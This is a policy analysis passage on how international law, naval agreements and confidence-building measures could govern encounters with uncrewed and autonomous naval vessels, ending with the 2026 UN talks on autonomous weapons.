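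The US-China memorandum has a weaker record. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones several times since 2014, in breach of the COLREGs. CNAS also points to the land border between India and China, where agreements to limit weapons did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. Those agreements may still have kept the death toll down, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. A government may also use the other side's violation of an agreement to justify escalating.

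Existing agreements leave practical as well as legal gaps for uncrewed craft. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge, but it has no rule against blinding an uncrewed vessel's cameras or jamming its link. INCSEA did not protect the MQ-9 that Russian fighters brought down in 2023, because the aircraft had no pilot on board.

Some of the existing rules would help if navies wrote them into software. In the earlier example, vessel A locked its fire-control radar on vessel B, and B fired. If A's navy had programmed it to follow CUES as a binding rule, A would have used a camera or an ordinary radar instead. The cutter is a harder case because CUES is for navies and the memorandum is for military vessels, so neither clearly covers a coast guard.

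### Can a camera keep a lookout?

The COLREGs cover both the cutter and the uncrewed vessel. A vessel drifting with its engines off still counts as under way, so it may have to move if the cutter crosses from its right.

The lookout rule requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and all other suitable means. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute concludes that uncrewed vessels break this rule. The rule does not plainly require the lookout to be on board, but courts and seamanship manuals have long understood a lookout to be a trained person at the scene. Even if a camera and a remote operator could replace that person, satellite links are too unreliable for a continuous watch.

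The second argument is weaker if software on the vessel watches the camera, because the software can do so without any link. The first could still matter in court, since the vessel's owner might share the blame for a collision even if the other ship caused most of it. China and Iran have cited safety to justify taking American craft, and the article predicts more seizures while the rules remain unclear. But a foreign navy has no right to seize a government vessel for breaking the lookout rule.

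The article recommends new international rules that would require an all-round infrared camera and a microphone that can pick up ships' sound signals, and would specify how crewed and uncrewed vessels give way to each other. Shugart adds that the COLREGs need new wording on lights, distress signals, the role of a ship's master and the responsibility of remote operators.

### The code for autonomous cargo ships

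The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, remotely controlled and autonomous cargo ships should be as safe as conventional ones. The code took effect on 1 July. Ship Management International's *IMO adopts first global Code for autonomous ships* reports that states will not have to apply it for at least two years, and The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026) gives 2032 as the target for a binding version.

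Progress has been slow. IMO committees began studying the subject in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In early 2024, the IMO still planned a voluntary code for 2025 and a binding one for 2028.

The code covers matters such as firefighting, cargo handling and liability, and applies only to large cargo ships on international voyages. It does not cover when an armed vessel may shoot. It also defines autonomy broadly. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* analyses an advanced draft, under which a ship with people on board can count as autonomous if its equipment or systems can run without human help. The code's main value for navies may be indirect, because it will get mariners used to ships with nobody on the bridge.

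National rules for naval craft are also unfinished. In September 2026 a British defence minister told Parliament that work with the military's maritime regulator on classifying uncrewed surface vessels was continuing (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). The Royal Navy already operates its autonomous craft under the ministry's health, safety and environmental regulations. Like the IMO's code, these regulations cover safe operation, not the use of force.

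### A whole rule set or one promise

A navy can issue its own warnings without waiting for any of these bodies. In May 2020 the US Navy advised ships in and around the Persian Gulf to stay at least 100 metres from its warships, and warned that it might treat armed vessels that came closer as a threat. The notice gave captains a distance to keep without revealing when an American commander would fire.

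Publishing the whole rule set would reveal far more to an attacker but might not help an honest captain much. Suppose a navy announced that its vessels fire when the estimated chance of an attack reaches 99%. The cutter's captain still would not know what score the classifier would give a fast, silent approach. A rival also could not confirm that the published rules were the ones on board.

A warning distance is much easier to check. If a navy announces that its uncrewed vessels warn every ship that comes within 2 nautical miles, any captain can test this by sailing inside that distance and listening for the warning. The test is fairly safe because the vessel should only send a message.

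The announcement would also make the software's alarms more reliable. In the earlier crisis in which harmless ships acted aggressively, 500 of 10,000 approaches were attacks, and only 20% of alarms were for attackers. Suppose 90% of the harmless ships now stay outside 2 miles, while every attacker still comes closer. The alarm would sound for 475 attackers and for 190 of the 950 remaining harmless ships, so 71% of alarms would be for attackers. That is well below the 98% that would justify firing to save the vessel. An attacker with a missile or a deck gun could also strike from outside the line.

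A promise not to fire first would be more valuable to the cutter's captain, but harder to trust. A rival could never prove by observation that the promise would hold, though a single shot could disprove it. After about 150 close approaches without a shot, the rival could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% would end in one, provided that the encounters were typical and the software stayed the same. The owner could still choose when to break the promise once.

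The promise is also easy to exploit, because a captain who fully believed it would have little to fear from seizing the vessel. The owner may accept this risk for a lone vessel that carries few secrets. But a vessel that guards a tanker would need an exception for protecting people, and a rival could not see how the software applied that exception.

### From a declaration to a full agreement

CNAS recommends three steps towards confidence-building measures, which are agreed or unilateral steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding:

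1. The United States declares that it will apply the US-China memorandum, its supplement and CUES to uncrewed craft. Allies and partners that have adopted CUES make matching statements. The suggested group is Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea.
2. The United States and China use their existing maritime talks to make small changes, so that their agreements explicitly cover uncrewed craft.
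3. They negotiate a fuller agreement. It would provide working radio frequencies, protect navigation sensors and control links from interference, require uncrewed aircraft to fly safely near others, and ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

Either side could suspend these measures, except the nuclear ban, at any time. Shugart would also include signals to show that control of a craft has been lost, and areas where uncrewed craft operate unarmed.

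Starting with a declaration does not require China's consent. CNAS also sees an advantage in defining the problem first, because other governments find it hard to change the terms of a debate later. China may object for the same reason, and Shugart accepts that a declaration could make Beijing more suspicious.

The second step may contain the most useful change for American and Chinese naval craft. Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. If that rule explicitly covered uncrewed craft, it would address seizure, the dispute that has come up most often at sea. Each government could easily detect a violation, because it would see the boarding or lose the vessel. But a crew could claim to have mistaken the craft for wreckage. The rule would also need to cover coast guards to help in the cutter example.

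The right to suspend makes an agreement easier to accept, because a government can drop a rule without breaking it. But the protection could disappear during the crisis in which the cutter meets the vessel. The other side might also see a suspension as preparation for an attack. A required notice period, such as 48 hours, would give navies time to move their vessels apart, though a government planning a surprise attack would ignore it.

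Both sides might set the measures aside in a serious crisis, so Shugart expects them to help more in ordinary times, when safer encounters could prevent a crisis from starting. The measures most likely to last are those a navy would be worse off without. A vessel that warns other ships avoids some unwanted fights, so its owner has a reason to keep the warnings on. But a navy that follows a rule against jamming gives up an advantage as soon as fighting seems likely.

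### Signals and radio frequencies

A shared working frequency would let the cutter's captain call the uncrewed vessel and reach its operator, or at least a program that could answer simple questions. Any ship could check that the channel worked by using it. But a third party could reply in the vessel's name. An attacker could also jam the channel, so the vessel should never treat silence on it as hostile. And a navy would stop transmitting when it wanted to hide.

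New equipment could make standard signals more practical. According to ABS's *Brief*, the IMO meeting that adopted the autonomous ships code also introduced the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) as an alternative to AIS. VDES can carry much more data than AIS, so a vessel could use it to broadcast a set message such as "uncrewed" or "control link lost", with a code to prove who sent it.

A signal showing whether a vessel is autonomous or remotely operated would be less useful, because a rival could not check it and a navy could switch modes without changing the signal.

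Signalling that a vessel is out of control raises a similar difficulty. Shugart wants navies to be able to tell one another when a vessel has "gone rogue". A vessel can automatically broadcast that its link has failed. But it may send no such signal if hackers have taken it over or its classifier is faulty, so its owner must also be able to warn other governments. A 1971 US-Soviet agreement provides a precedent. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion.

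A government could falsely report that it had lost control of a vessel to excuse an attack it had ordered. The agreement could make this lie less attractive by, for example, allowing any ship to disable or tow away a vessel whose owner had reported it out of control. But that would also make owners slower to report real failures, especially if the vessel carried secrets, so the agreement might require whoever recovers the vessel to return it.

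These warnings need a communication channel that someone will answer. According to CNAS, China tends to treat military hotlines as a reward for better American behaviour, while the United States considers them most useful when relations are worst. A local radio broadcast is therefore more likely to work during a 15-minute encounter than a call between capitals.

### Unarmed zones and nuclear weapons

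Shugart suggests that the two sides define types of areas where uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. He doubts they would agree on permanent locations, so either or both could announce a zone when tensions rose. In the cutter example, such a zone would prevent the worst outcome, because an unarmed vessel could not shoot the cutter's crew.

A rival can see whether a surface vessel is inside the zone, but not whether its containers hold missiles, so the captain of the cutter would still have some reason to fear the vessel. Underwater craft may go unnoticed.

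A zone could also be used to support a territorial claim. If China announced one across the disputed parts of the South China Sea, American compliance might look like acceptance that China could make rules there. The two governments could limit this risk by stating that a zone has no effect on any claim and by requiring both to agree before it applies. But requiring consent would remove much of the speed that makes such zones useful in a crisis.

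A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vessels would do little for the cutter's captain, who is worried about guns and missiles. It is meant to limit the damage if an encounter like the one between American warships and the submarine B-59 in 1962 goes badly. It may be the easiest commitment to accept, since few commanders would want to lose a nuclear weapon along with a drone. CNAS proposes the ban despite rating it as hard to verify. A bilateral ban would leave out Russia, which has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

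### An agreement on incidents

In a 2021 CNAS paper, *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on INCSEA. It would aim to reduce accidental escalation and clarify whether anyone had intended a machine's actions.

The annual meetings may be the part of INCSEA most worth copying. Two navies could compare their recordings of the same encounter, which would make it harder for either to edit its own. They might discover, before it leads to a shot, that one side's radar checks trigger the other's warnings. They could also stage encounters between unarmed vessels, though neither navy could be sure that the other had loaded the software it uses on patrol.

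Each navy would have reason to withhold full recordings, because they show how far away a vessel's sensors can detect objects and which behaviour sets off its alarm. A rival could use both to plan an attack. A short report could leave out the raw data and give only the times, positions, warnings and whether a person had ordered any shot. The other side could not verify whether a person had given the order, but it would be more likely to believe a navy's account of a serious malfunction if that navy had admitted embarrassing ones in the past.

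Such an agreement works too slowly to stop an encounter already under way. It could help afterwards, when the cutter's government has to decide whether a shot was the start of a war, but it would have to require the two sides to exchange reports within hours rather than at the next annual meeting.

### Chinese objections

CNAS describes several differences between Chinese and American thinking on verification. China tends to see inspections as favoring the stronger side, and some Chinese experts believe the United States misused arms control inspections to gain an opening into Soviet society. China also tends to want trust before it accepts verification, whereas Western governments hope verification will create trust. Finally, China prefers multilateral arrangements to bilateral ones.

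These views are a problem for a bilateral agreement with inspections, but much less of a problem for measures that any passing ship can check. They also suggest that the regional meetings that produced CUES may be a better place to start than talks between Washington and Beijing.

China's military doctrine emphasizes "effective control" of a crisis, which gives Beijing a reason to prevent accidental clashes. But Shugart also thinks that Chinese officials deliberately make American operations near China seem risky in order to discourage them. If he is right, safer encounters would reduce that pressure.

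Valencia objects mainly to the way the United States makes its rules. He argues that Washington interprets the law of the sea to suit itself while refusing to join the main treaty, and that it should negotiate rules for drones with other states, especially China and Russia. He also warns that other states could interpret the law to suit themselves. If many coastal states banned drones from gathering intelligence in the waters under their jurisdiction, their practice could become customary law over American objections. A government could easily adopt his argument, though his essay is not an official Chinese statement.

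Part of a unilateral declaration could avoid this objection. A promise by the United States that its vessels will give a warning at 2 miles would limit only its own forces, whereas a declaration that other states may not board its uncrewed vessels would claim a right that others dispute. Separating the two would let China welcome the promise without accepting the claim.

### What a treaty would add

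Many governments would prefer a treaty on autonomous weapons. The approach with the most support has two tiers. As Persi Paoli and colleagues describe it, states would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants states to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS), shows what the regulation might contain. Under the draft, states should limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, as well as where, for how long and how many times. They should use it only against military objects, and should be able to deactivate it in good time or build it to deactivate or destroy itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission settings significantly without human intervention.

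Several of these limits would help in the cutter example. Requiring a person to approve each attack after the first could stop an exchange of fire from growing, though it would not prevent the first shot. Allowing attacks only on military objects might rule out firing on a coast guard ship at all.

But the draft covers only autonomous weapons, so it leaves out remotely operated vessels. Its main rules come from the law of armed conflict, so they would not settle a peacetime encounter like the cutter's. States would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents, with no international inspections.

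CNAS considers confidence-building measures more realistic than a ban. Almost fully autonomous weapons are already in service, the difference between remote control and autonomy is mostly software, and governments would probably abandon limits in a major war. These are strong reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but they count less against a treaty that limits targets or patrol areas, because some violations would be visible. States could also combine confidence-building measures with legal limits, since a warning signal does not depend on how much autonomy the law allows.

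### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported the draft text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. The count comes from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), an article in a newsletter from the advocacy group Lex International.

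The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. At about 2 a.m. it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

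The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that it could be seen as falling short. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Any one member can still block a binding text.

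Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Negotiations could move faster there because no opponent would have a veto. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban, and their uncrewed vessels are among the most likely to meet a rival's ships in a crisis.
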